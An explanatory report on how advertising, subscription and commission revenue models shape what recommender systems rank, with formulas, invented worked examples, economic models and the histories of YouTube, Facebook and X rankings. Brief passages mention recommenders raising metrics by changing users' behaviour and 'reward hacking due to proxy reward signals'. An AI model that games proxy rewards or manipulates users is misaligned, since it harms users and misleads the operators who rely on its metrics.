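# How revenue models shape what recommendation systems promote

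## How does a revenue model get into a recommender?

A recommender is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the videos on a YouTube home page, the posts in a social feed, the songs that play when an album ends, or the products under a search box. Large platforms hold far more items than anyone could browse, so the ordering determines much of what people watch, read and buy. Some of the companies that run recommenders sell advertising, some charge for access, some take a cut of each sale, and many combine these. Critics have suspected since the 1990s that how a company earns money affects how its recommender orders items. Detecting this effect requires some knowledge of how the ordering is produced, because money can influence it at several points, and only some of them are visible in the software.

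### From catalogue to screen

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which describes YouTube's system, divides a large video recommender into four stages. Candidate generation cuts the catalogue down to a short list. A prediction model then estimates what the user would do with each video on the list, such as click on it or watch it for ten minutes. Ranking combines the estimates for each video into a ranking score and sorts the videos by it. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that one topic does not fill the screen.

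The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its main feed, so its stages are easy to see. According to X (2026), candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from a similarity search across everyone else's posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, share or dwell on each post, and how likely they are to mute its author or report it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 version, reports a few thousand candidates per request, of which 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the screen.

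The step from predictions to score usually looks something like this:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k} w_k \, p_k(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, and $k$ is a kind of action the model predicts, such as a like, reply or report. The term $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $k$ on this item (or a predicted amount, such as seconds watched). The weight $w_k$ is the number of points that action is worth, which is negative for an unwelcome action such as a report. The sign $\sum$ means "add these up over all the actions".

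In the X code as the blogger reads it, a like has weight 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Take two invented posts. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply; post B gets 4% and 3%. Each has a 0.01% chance of a report. Post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.08, and post B scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.023, or about 0.15. B goes on top, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Swap the weights for likes and replies and A wins easily, with every prediction unchanged. So the weights carry a policy, and the predictions do not. (The weights multiply forecasts about one viewer, not counts of past actions. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes misreads the formula, and the report weight is large partly because reports are so rare.)

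The stages are less distinct in newer systems. Wu and colleagues describe how YouTube replaced its hand-built formula with a learned one. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went further. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes videos directly for about a quarter of all requests, and a second network that learns a personalised preference score in place of a fixed sum. Kuaishou's engineers still adjust a weight for each kind of behaviour, but they now use those weights to train the preference score.

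### Four places where money can enter

The prediction model learns from records of past behaviour, and someone has to decide which behaviour counts as a success, known as the training label. A shop can train on purchases. A site funded by advertising has a reason to train on minutes watched, since longer viewing leaves room for more ads, while a subscription service might prefer whatever behaviour best predicts renewal. Any weights applied later can reward only the actions that the model has learned to predict.

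A revenue model can also enter through a recommender's weights, since a company can give more points to the actions that earn it more. Advertising systems do this openly. *TwERC* (2023), a paper on Twitter's ad recommender, describes sorting ads by a combination of predicted engagement and advertisers' bids. The formula X gives for ordinary posts contains no bid, so a single feed can contain two rankings, only one of which includes a price.

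Revenue can also enter as an explicit boost or penalty, added to the score or applied afterwards. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists monetization, along with diversity and fairness, among the business objectives that companies add at re-ranking. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes recommenders that push demand toward more profitable items while still serving users acceptably well. This report calls this steering, which means ranking an item higher because it earns the platform more or costs it less, not because it suits the user better. Kuaishou's report includes "commercialization needs" among the goals that its engineers can add to the training reward, so steering is possible even in a design without separate stages. According to the blogger, X's ad-placement code can reorder posts after ranking so that ads appear only beside brand-safe content, which means advertisers' preferences can change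 the order of unpaid posts without any change to the ranking weights.

The hardest route to see from outside is the launch test. Before a company changes its recommender it usually runs an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group keeps the old one. The company compares some metric across the groups and launches the winner. Suppose engineers at an ad-funded platform raise the weight on replies from 5 to 6, and the test group brings in 0.3% more advertising money. They launch it. They do the same with the next change, and the next hundred. Write $w$ for the full set of weights and $M(w)$ for the metric measured among users who get them. The process tends toward

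$$w^{*}=\arg\max_{w} M(w),$$

the weights, among those tried, for which $M$ comes out highest. If $M$ is revenue, the company ends up with a revenue-seeking recommender. Its code contains nothing but numbers attached to likes and replies.

Some companies run this outer search deliberately. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that chooses the weights to maximise a "North Star" such as long-term retention or growth. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can raise their performance by changing their users instead of serving them better. In toy environments, adding an outer loop of learning around the ordinary training could bring out that behaviour. A launch process is a similar outer loop, in which product managers take part.

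How often revenue is really the $M$ is much less certain. The best public description comes from Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, who wrote up a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. They separate four things that people may mean by a platform's "objective":

| Level | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Company or team goals | Daily users, revenue, quality |
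| Comparison over 6–12 months with users who do not get the new features | Changes in daily users, impressions, quality |
| Launch tests of one or two weeks | Changes in clicks, impressions, quality |
| The ranking formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Revenue appears only in the top row. In the lower rows, staff work with metrics that respond within days, and revenue influences their work to the extent that managers chose those metrics because they predict revenue. YouTube's recent publications fit this pattern. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, report live tests with tens of millions of users in each group. One change to notifications raised daily active users by 0.17% and "valued watch time" by 0.19%, with 7% fewer notifications sent. They report no revenue figures, though they say they keep some metric definitions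 abstract for proprietary reasons.

The length of a test matters as much as its metric. Cunningham and colleagues recount an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that decides on two weeks of data can therefore launch a ranking that another company with the same goal would reject after a longer test.

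### What the platform is paid for, and what it pays for

A revenue model describes who pays the platform and for what. Under advertising, advertisers pay for attention, and income depends on how long people stay, how many ads they see per hour (the ad load) and the price of each ad. Under subscription, users pay a recurring fee for access. An extra hour of viewing brings in no money by itself, but when a user cancels, the platform loses all the fees that would have followed. Under per-item payment, the platform earns a commission or margin on each transaction, such as a sale or rental.

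Few large platforms rely on a single revenue model. YouTube sells advertising, an ad-free subscription and film rentals. Amazon takes commissions from outside sellers, charges them for ads, and sells membership to shoppers. Economists also model these mixtures. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) calls a platform subscription-based if it shows no ads, purely ad-funded if nobody pays a price, and hybrid in every other case. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) adds commissions, which that classification omits. Its platform collects advertising payments and a fixed fraction of each sale, and also gives some weight to consumers' benefit, for example because satisfied customers return.

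A platform's income and its payments to creators can follow different rules, though discussions of incentives often conflate them. A music subscriber pays the same fee for ten songs a month or a thousand, but the service owes royalties to rights holders according to what people play. Some e-book subscriptions charge readers a flat fee and pay authors by the page read. Income gives the platform a reason to favour some kinds of use. Payouts can give it a reason to favour cheaper items, and they also shape what creators decide to make before any ranking happens.

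### Hidden objectives and Goodhart's law

A recommender's hidden objective is the quantity that its labels, weights, tests and business rules together tend to raise, whether or not anyone wrote it down as the goal. Nobody needs to have concealed it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that people working in teams choose and evaluate recommenders' objectives. Many sensible decisions by different teams can together push the system toward a result that no team chose.

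Almost everything in the chain is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the platform cares about. Watch time stands in for enjoyment, and daily visits stand in for loyalty or future income. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. A proxy can be treated as the true value plus an error, so selecting the items with the highest proxy scores picks out items with large errors in their favour as well as items with high value. The more selective the ranking, the more the errors count. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg described an example that Cunningham and colleagues cite: people engage more with posts that come closer to the limit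 of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Kuaishou's engineers list the same danger in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), as potential "reward hacking due to proxy reward signals".

Goodhart's law applies under any revenue model, so a charity's recommender trained on clicks would also promote clickbait. Evidence that engagement ranking promotes things people regret is therefore evidence about using engagement as a proxy for what people value. It does not by itself show that advertising is to blame.

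### An early warning

In 1998, before Google had a business, Stanford doctoral students Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They made the prediction in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Their prototype answered the query "cellular phone" with a study on the dangers of phoning while driving, a result that a company selling phone ads would struggle to justify to its advertisers. They worried most about bias too small to notice, such as slightly raising the scores of "friendly" companies and slightly lowering those of competitors. They also saw that selling ads could give a company a reason to leave its ordinary results poor. For example, one major engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for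 the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad on that query.

The argument about incentives is clear, and two years later Google was selling ads itself. But the airline story is weak evidence, because search engines in 1998 often gave poor results even when no advertiser was obviously involved. According to the same paper, most major commercial engines returned no page from whitehouse.gov for "bill clinton".

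### What would count as evidence

Modern feeds pose the same difficulty. Server logs record billions of clicks and minutes, whereas surveys reach a small fraction of users, so a team with no interest in revenue might well optimise clicks and minutes. Habit could also lead a team to do this, since engineers move between companies and copy published designs. Engagement ranking is also useful to any business that wants its users to return. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, around 2012, coincided with its efforts to make advertising pay at scale, so the same history supports two accounts of whose interests the change served.

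Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different rankings. One is a platform that starts selling an ad-free plan while its catalogue and engineers stay the same. If advertising income sets the objective, the platform should begin to rank differently for subscribers to that plan, or at least test doing so. If both groups of users keep getting the same model, then habit, engineering cost or retention, which earns money under either plan, looks like the better explanation. Another case is a pair of songs or products that a given user would like equally but that earn the platform different amounts. Ease of measurement would not explain why the more profitable one ranked higher. Outside auditors would find it hard to match such items, because the platform has much better data on what users like.

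The most direct evidence would be records of launch decisions, especially those where a new version made users happier but earned less, or the reverse. Revenue and watch time are both easy to log, so a company that regularly gave up watch time to protect revenue could not claim it did so because revenue was easier to measure. Such records mostly surface through leaks and lawsuits. Published code is weaker evidence. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that X's August 2026 release included the parameters that weight each signal. Anyone can now check that the formula counts a reply ten times as much as a like, but not whether the company chose that weight to encourage conversation or to sell ads.

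## What should each revenue model reward, in theory?

Because companies rarely publish their launch decisions, much of the argument about revenue models rests on theory. Economists ask which items a company would promote if it knew how every item affected its income, then add complications such as rivals, impulsive users or misleading ads. They start from simple accounting. Write a platform's yearly profit from one user as

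$$\pi = \underbrace{p\,a\,T}_{\text{advertising}} + \underbrace{f\,r}_{\text{subscription}} + \underbrace{m\,s}_{\text{commission}} - \underbrace{c}_{\text{royalties}}$$

Here $p$ is the price of one ad, $a$ is the ad load in ads per minute, and $T$ is the minutes the user spends on the service. The fee is $f$, and the chance that the user renews is $r$. The platform earns a commission $m$ on each purchase, and the user makes $s$ purchases on average. The platform pays $c$ to the owners of the content. A purely ad-funded service earns only the first term, while a company like Amazon earns all three.

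### What one more showing is worth

Suppose the recommender gives item $i$ one extra showing, while prices and ad load stay the same. Profit changes by

$$\Delta\pi_i = p\,a\,\Delta T_i + f\,\Delta r_i + m\,\Delta s_i - c_i$$

Each $\Delta$ measures what showing an item causes, compared with what the user would have done otherwise. An ad-funded service should therefore rank items by the minutes they add, a subscription service by their effect on renewal, and a shop by the purchases they cause. Because of the last term, any service that pays royalties per play has a reason to prefer items with lower royalties, whatever its source of income. The example below sets that term to zero.

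The numbers in this example are invented. The service can show a video of two celebrities quarrelling, a lecture, or a review of a kitchen gadget. Advertising brings in one cent a minute (a two-cent ad every two minutes), a renewal is worth $60, and each purchase earns a $4 commission.

| Item | Minutes added | Change in chance of renewal | Chance of a purchase | Value under advertising | Value under subscription | Value under commission |
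|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 20 | −0.2 points | 0.1% | **$0.20** | −$0.12 | $0.004 |
| Lecture | 10 | +0.3 points | 0.5% | $0.10 | **$0.18** | $0.02 |
| Review | 3 | +0.1 points | 5% | $0.03 | $0.06 | **$0.20** |

A different item ranks first under each model, although the user and the catalogue are the same. A service with all three kinds of income would add up the columns, valuing the lecture at 30 cents, the review at 29 and the quarrel at about 8. A slightly higher commission would therefore put the review first. When revenue is mixed, outsiders will find the ranking hard to predict unless they know the prices.

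The advertising column includes only revenue from today's ads. A free service also loses future ad revenue when users leave, and a patient company would count that loss. Suppose the quarrel and the lecture affect a free user's chance of coming back next year as much as they affect a subscriber's chance of renewing. The quarrel earns 10 cents more today but leaves the chance of return half a percentage point lower than the lecture would. If a returning user is worth more than $20 in future advertising, the lecture ranks first under advertising too. So part of the supposed difference between advertising and subscription comes from how far ahead the company looks.

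The example also assumes that the quarrel makes visits longer. If someone always stops after an hour, 20 minutes of quarrel replace 20 minutes of something else, and the ads earn a cent a minute either way. An ad-funded service would then have no reason to prefer the quarrel, unless the quarrel took those minutes from a rival service. A subscription service would need to compare items by value per minute, and the review (2 cents) would rank slightly above the lecture (1.8 cents).

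### Minutes as a stand-in for renewal

A subscription service can accidentally end up with the same ranking as an advertising-funded one. Its engineers need a score for each video within days, but each subscriber in the example decides only once a year whether to renew. If about nine in ten subscribers renew, a standard A/B test would need roughly 360,000 people in each group to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points in the renewal rate, and the company would have to wait for their subscriptions to come up for renewal. Minutes watched are available the same evening, so the engineers may rank videos by those instead.

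Suppose the team notices that people who watch more are more likely to renew, and trains the recommender on minutes. It ranks the quarrel first with 20 minutes, the lecture second with 10 and the review third with 3. This is the same as the advertising ranking, because multiplying every item's minutes by one cent does not change their order. Each time the service shows the quarrel instead of the lecture, it loses 30 cents of expected renewal income while its engagement figures improve. The correlation may be real, since keen subscribers both watch a lot and renew, but a video that adds minutes does not necessarily add renewals.

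Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform can hurt users by inferring what they want from what they do, even when the platform does not care about money. The platform in their model wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

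Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After every item, the impulsive side takes another one automatically if the last item appealed to it, which happens with probability $\mu$. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness". Only when the impulsive side loses interest can the reflective side decide to leave. The reflective side gets value $v$ from each item and still wants another one with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, it gains nothing from further items. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected number of items per visit, $L$, and the expected benefit to the reflective side, $B$, are

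$$L=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{\mu}{1-\mu},\qquad B=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{\mu W}{1-\mu}.$$

The first fraction in each formula covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the part when the user was unable to stop. The user foresees both parts and stays away if $B$ is negative.

With $v=2$, $W=1$, $q=0.9$ and content that has no moreishness, the user sees 10 items and gets a benefit of 10. If the platform finds content that stays interesting for longer, raising $q$ to 0.95, the visit grows to 20 items and the benefit to 20. If it instead raises moreishness to 10/11, the visit also grows to 20 items, but the benefit falls to zero. The platform sees the visit double in length in both cases. If it keeps raising moreishness, the user quits altogether, which matches the familiar pattern of heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts. Moreish content can also be better content,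 in which case engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge.

The result depends on the platform having no data except behaviour during visits. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little data of another kind could help separate the two cases. A subscription fee would provide some, since subscribers who get too little benefit will cancel. But this protection is limited. Suppose, going beyond their model, that the fee for each visit were equivalent to 5 units of benefit. The user would then quit once $B$ fell below 5, so a platform that maximised time would stop at 15 items instead of 20. The content would be less moreish, but the user would still have no net benefit after paying.

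### Does charging users remove the incentive?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, give the clearest argument that it does. Their platform chooses what share $h$ of the feed consists of harmful content. Users decide whether to join and how much time $q$ to spend, and each one who joins gets

$$\max_q\; u(q,h)-w(1+a)q,$$

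where $w$ is the value of the user's time and $a$ is the ad load, which makes each minute of content more costly. Harmful content lowers the user's overall benefit $u$ but makes the next minute harder to give up. Economists describe such content as complementary to time spent. An argument with a stranger can have this quality, since people may wish they had never opened the thread and still want to see the next reply.

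A platform funded by advertising sells the total time its users spend on it. Harmful content makes some people leave and the rest stay longer, so showing it is profitable when the extra minutes outweigh the lost ones. A platform funded by subscriptions sells the overall benefit of using it, and the fee it can charge falls as harmful content increases. Longer visits add to its costs without bringing in money, so it has no reason to show harmful content. This result assumes that harmful content holds people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding toxic posts from randomly chosen users.

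The argument for subscription can fail if users value each other's activity. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues model a platform where each person's benefit depends on how much time everyone else spends there. Harmful content then lowers what people will pay by reducing their benefit directly, but raises it by making the platform busier. A subscription service can profit from showing harmful content if the second effect is strong, its user base is large and few users would leave over a higher fee. Quarrels might keep a paid discussion forum so lively that members who dislike them still renew. This exception covers most social media, but it matters much less for a film library, where one subscriber hardly notices what the others watch.

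The appendix also gives a reason to be cautious about judging a platform by its public clean-up efforts. If users like seeing rule-breakers punished, an ad-funded platform may profit from filling feeds with harmful posts and conspicuously removing some of them.

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, agree that fees improve content but find that users can be better off without fees. In their model, a platform chooses how addictive to make its service. They define a more addictive service as one that gives the user less benefit overall but more benefit from each additional minute. Random prize boxes in a video game or endless scrolling might do this. Users see how addictive each platform is, choose which ones to join, and then divide their time among them. A free platform earns in proportion to the time users spend on it, while a paid platform earns a fixed price per user.

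In this model, paid platforms choose zero addictiveness because they gain nothing from extra minutes. Free platforms face a trade-off, because an addictive service discourages people from joining but takes users' time away from rivals once those users have joined. The outcome depends on how much spare time people have. If they have plenty, a free monopolist makes its service addictive to lengthen visits, and competition limits this by giving users an alternative. If users' total time is fixed, a monopolist gains nothing from addictiveness, but two rivals use it to take time from each other.

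We can compare the cases using Ichihashi and Kim's illustrative formula, in which a user who spends time $t$ on a platform with addictiveness $d$ gets a benefit of $1-e^{-(t-d)}$. Suppose the user has two units of time and no better use for them.

| Market | Addictiveness | Price per platform | User's benefit after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free platform | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two free platforms | 0.51 | 0 | 0.77 |
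| Two paid platforms | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| One paid platform | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

The two paid platforms offer a better service than the two free ones, but after paying for it the user ends up worse off. Ichihashi and Kim prove that this holds for two or more platforms when total time is fixed and has no other use. Each platform, free or paid, can make its offer worse only until the user would rather drop it and spend the time on the other one. Dropping a platform is more attractive when the remaining service is addictive, because extra minutes there are worth more. The free services are more addictive, so each free platform has to give the user a better deal.

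This result requires that people can use several services at once. If everyone could join only one, competing free platforms would cut addictiveness to zero. The top row of the table also depends on an assumption. A free monopolist gets two units of the user's time however addictive its service is, so it is indifferent about addictiveness, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it then does what is best for the user. They show that the assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost something to build. The distinction between quality and price holds either way, because a subscription can improve a recommender's choices while the company charges users more than the improvement is worth to them.

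### Which platform removes more?

Content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules, gives another reason to doubt that subscriptions always clean up a feed. In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang place users on a scale from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. They assume that more extreme users enjoy posting more, and that everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own but tolerates milder ones. The platform chooses a cutoff and removes every post above it, which drives out the people who wrote those posts and attracts milder users who had stayed away because of them.

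An ad-funded platform in this model earns a fixed amount per user and wants the biggest audience. A subscription platform chooses a cutoff and a fee together. Let $v$ be the pleasure of reading a feed with nothing offensive in it, and let $\alpha$ measure how steeply the pleasure of posting rises with extremeness. The ad-funded platform moderates when $\alpha$ is below $\sqrt{2v}$ and uses that same value as its cutoff. The subscription platform moderates only when $\alpha$ is below a lower threshold, but then sets a stricter cutoff of $\sqrt{2v/3}$.

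With $v=0.3$, the ad-funded platform removes posts above 0.77 and the subscription platform removes posts above 0.45, but the subscription platform moderates only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.36. When $\alpha$ is between 0.36 and 0.77, the ad-funded platform moderates and the subscription platform removes nothing. A fee already keeps out mild users, who get little from posting, and the people still willing to pay are less bothered by extreme posts, so the platform would gain little by removing them. If it tries to attract mild users, it can offer them both a cleaner feed and a lower fee, so it removes more posts than a platform that can offer only the cleaner feed. Subscription platforms should therefore have either the most extreme content or the least extreme.

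This conflicts with Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' result that a fee removes the incentive to show harmful content. The results differ because in their model harmful content makes the platform worse for every user, while in the moderation model the most extreme users enjoy the platform most, so a company can profit by charging them. A subscription newsletter service with very few rules could be an example, whereas a general entertainment service would aim for the milder majority.

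Liu and colleagues also checked their predictions against 103 social media platforms, using paid graders to code the published moderation policies. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive policies than subscription ones. Both findings fit the model, but two platforms are very few, and a written policy may differ from what moderators remove. The model also has limited relevance to recommenders, because its users see everything that isn't removed, whereas a real platform can leave a post up and rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it.

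### Ads that mislead some of their audience

In the largest of these models, the harm comes from the ads themselves. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that offers entertainment, a firm that advertises one product on it, and users who do not know whether the product will suit them. An ad gives each viewer an encouraging or discouraging impression of the product. Sophisticated users know how often a targeted ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate it.

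One of their examples shows the size of the mistake. A product suits half of all users, and its ad encourages 70% of the users the product suits and 30% of the rest. A sophisticated user puts the chance that the product suits them at 70% after an encouraging ad and 30% after a discouraging one. Equal numbers of users see each kind of ad, so the average estimate stays at 50%. A naive user who believes that ads never encourage the wrong people is certain that the product suits them after an encouraging ad and puts the chance at 23% after a discouraging one. The average estimate then rises to about 62%.

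The firm's sales in the model depend on that average. Ads shown to sophisticated users help them choose better but do not raise total sales, so the firm will not pay for them. Ads shown to naive users do raise sales, and the platform collects the extra profit through its ad prices. The firm gains exactly nothing from informing sophisticated users because the model assumes that demand is a straight line. With other demand curves, the firm could gain or lose from informing them, but naive users would still be the more profitable audience.

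If the platform has to choose between ads and a subscription, it chooses ads when they mislead naive users enough. It then shows as many ads as naive users will tolerate, and sophisticated users leave. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Naive users buy too much of a product that does not suit them. Sophisticated users pay more for the product because the firm raises its price to exploit the inflated demand. Adding sophisticated users to the population makes ads less attractive, since the platform would lose more fees by driving them out.

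Offering both plans removes that protection. The platform can sell a subscription to sophisticated users and keep naive ones on a free plan full of ads, so it sometimes chooses heavy advertising where it would otherwise have charged everyone a fee. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition does not solve the problem. Two platforms will undercut each other's fees until both are free, leaving advertising as their only income. They then compete on the number of ads, which helps somewhat. But if they can also choose how misleading the ads are, each makes them as misleading as it can.

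One version of the model in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* requires every item to carry a fixed number of ads. The users who are least profitable to charge get a free plan, which pairs the platform's lowest-quality items with its most profitable ads. The plan includes higher-quality items only while each one still adds to profit, because a better free plan would tempt paying users to stop paying. A recommender on the free plan would therefore have a reason to hold back good items.

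*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models platforms that sell access to language models, reaches a more favorable conclusion about mixed plans. It finds that combining ads with subscriptions raises total welfare compared with subscriptions alone, in all the cases for which it derives the platform's best plan. The two findings can both be true because Acemoglu and colleagues measure users' welfare, while *Monetizing Intelligence* also counts the platform's profit, which can rise even when users become worse off.

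Acemoglu and colleagues do not model ranking. In their model, every user who joins spends the same amount of time, and every minute of entertainment is equally good. Their results therefore explain why a platform might show too many ads, or misleading ones, but do not support the claim that advertising fills feeds with quarrels. Most of the other models also take the supply of posts and videos as given, whereas *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) lets creators adjust the quality of their work to the exposure they expect.

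### Do users see the harm coming?

Much of the case for subscriptions depends on people knowing what a service does to them. In the models of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues and of Ichihashi and Kim, users may lose control once they are watching, but they judge the service correctly when they decide whether to join, so the fee a company can charge falls as its service gets worse. If people do not recognize the harm, they will pay as much for a harmful feed as for a good one, and the company loses nothing by offering the harmful one.

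Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, start from the opposite premise, which they treat as well documented, that most social media users ignore the harmful effects of content when choosing a platform. In the three-item example, ignoring those effects would bring the quarrel's effect on renewal from −0.2 points to around zero. The subscription service would still prefer the lecture, provided subscribers noticed its benefits, but it would have no strong reason to keep the quarrel out. If subscribers credited the service with an entertaining evening and blamed themselves for the lost sleep, the quarrel could even raise renewals.

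Renewal should be better evidence than joining that users think a service is worth the money, because a subscriber who renews has already used it for a month or a year. But many subscriptions renew automatically, and some people keep paying for services they have forgotten about. Subscription payments are therefore weaker evidence of what users value than the simplest models assume, though still better evidence than time spent on the service.

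### The case for taxing advertising

If advertising leads companies to do harm, a government could make it less profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues make the most developed argument for this. In their model, an ideal planner would show everyone some ads, because ads carry real information, but would show fewer to naive users than to sophisticated ones. But naive users overrate ads and would always pick the plan with more of them, so the planner has to settle for a single plan with an intermediate ad load. A government could achieve this by taxing any advertising above that load and providing subsidies that lower the product's price and encourage platforms to waive their fees.

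They also consider a flat tax on advertising revenue, which would be much easier to collect. They prove that a high enough tax rate raises welfare whenever the platform would otherwise have chosen an ad-funded plan, but they do not estimate how high the rate must be. The tax works by discouraging ads and pushing companies toward subscriptions, so a rate too low to change a company's plans might achieve little.

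The profit formula shows why the same is true of ranking. A 50% tax on a purely ad-funded service would cut the value of the quarrel from 20 cents to 10, the lecture from 10 to 5 and the review from 3 to 1.5, so the quarrel would still come first. A flat tax can change the order only when the company also has untaxed income. Suppose it also earns $15 from each renewal, and only its ad income is taxed. Before the tax, the quarrel is worth 17 cents and the lecture 14.5. At any tax rate above 25%, the lecture ranks above the quarrel, because the tax reduces the value of minutes but not of renewals.

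*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes taxing the capture of attention more directly, with a Pigouvian tax. Such a tax charges companies for harm that their own accounts leave out, as a carbon tax does. Platforms would pay for their users' time, and the paper suggests spending the money on public education or on compensation for damage to mental health. It also cites an argument by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that taxing digital ads would encourage companies to adopt business models that do not rely on keeping people hooked.

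If the government charged by the minute, the ranking would depend on the rate. At half a cent a minute, the ad-funded service in the example would still earn half a cent from every minute and would keep the quarrel first. At one and a half cents, it would lose money on every minute and put the three-minute review first. The lecture would come second at both rates, even though it does the most for renewals, because the charge would be the same for a minute of the lecture as for a minute of the quarrel, as if they were equally harmful.

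## What do advertising-funded feeds learn to promote?

In the simplest theory, an ad-funded service ranks items by how much longer they keep people on the service. Enough has been published or leaked about the rankings at YouTube, Facebook and X to compare that prediction with what their engineers chose to reward. All three companies changed their ranking objectives more than once while continuing to sell ads.

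### YouTube: from clicks to minutes

Before 2012, YouTube's suggestions favored videos that people were likely to click. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and thumbnails, since a viewer who left after five seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. In March 2012 the company rebuilt its suggestions around watch time, and it did the same for search results later that year. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. Many ads ran before a video started, so fewer views meant fewer chances to show them. YouTube kept the change, which risked ad revenue in the short term but could lead to more ad sales later if people stayed longer and came back more often.

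Google's engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin published the method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained a model to tell apart impressions (single showings of a video to a user) that led to a click and impressions that did not. In training, each clicked impression counted in proportion to the time the user then watched, and each ignored impression counted once. Take $N$ similar impressions, of which $k$ led to clicks, with watch times $T_1$ to $T_k$. The model learns the odds

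$$\text{odds}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}T_i}{N-k}.$$

People click on few of the items they see, so $k$ is small and the odds are close to the average watch time per impression. If 1,000 impressions lead to 50 clicks and each viewer watches for six minutes, the odds are 300/950, or 0.32, and the average watch time per impression is 0.30 minutes.

Ranking videos by expected watch time penalizes clickbait. A video that 10% of people click and then watch for one minute scores about 0.1, while a documentary that 4% click and watch for eight minutes scores about 0.3. This ranking also favors length, because a three-minute song cannot get more than three minutes of watch time per click, however much people love it.

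YouTube has since replaced this ranker. In 2019 its engineers described a system that also predicted signs of satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The learned formula of Wu and colleagues came later. The "valued watch time" in the company's 2026 tests is based on the 2012 measure but is meant to exclude minutes that viewers did not find worthwhile.

### Facebook: points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in September 2021 show how the company scored them. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other. Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 60 likes would earn 60 points, and an argument with ten likes and five substantial comments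 would earn 160.

With this change, Facebook gave up some passive viewing to protect the commenting and posting it thought the feed depended on. Mark Zuckerberg warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook, and told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, so the change is hard to explain as an attempt to maximize time spent. According to the Journal, staff had noticed that users were commenting and posting less, and worried that they would eventually leave.

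The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had given the angry face the same five points as other emoji reactions, and that by 2019 its data scientists had found that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. Facebook had apparently rewarded anger for several years without gaining any extra use from it, which looks more like inertia than a deliberate choice to put ad revenue ahead of users' welfare.

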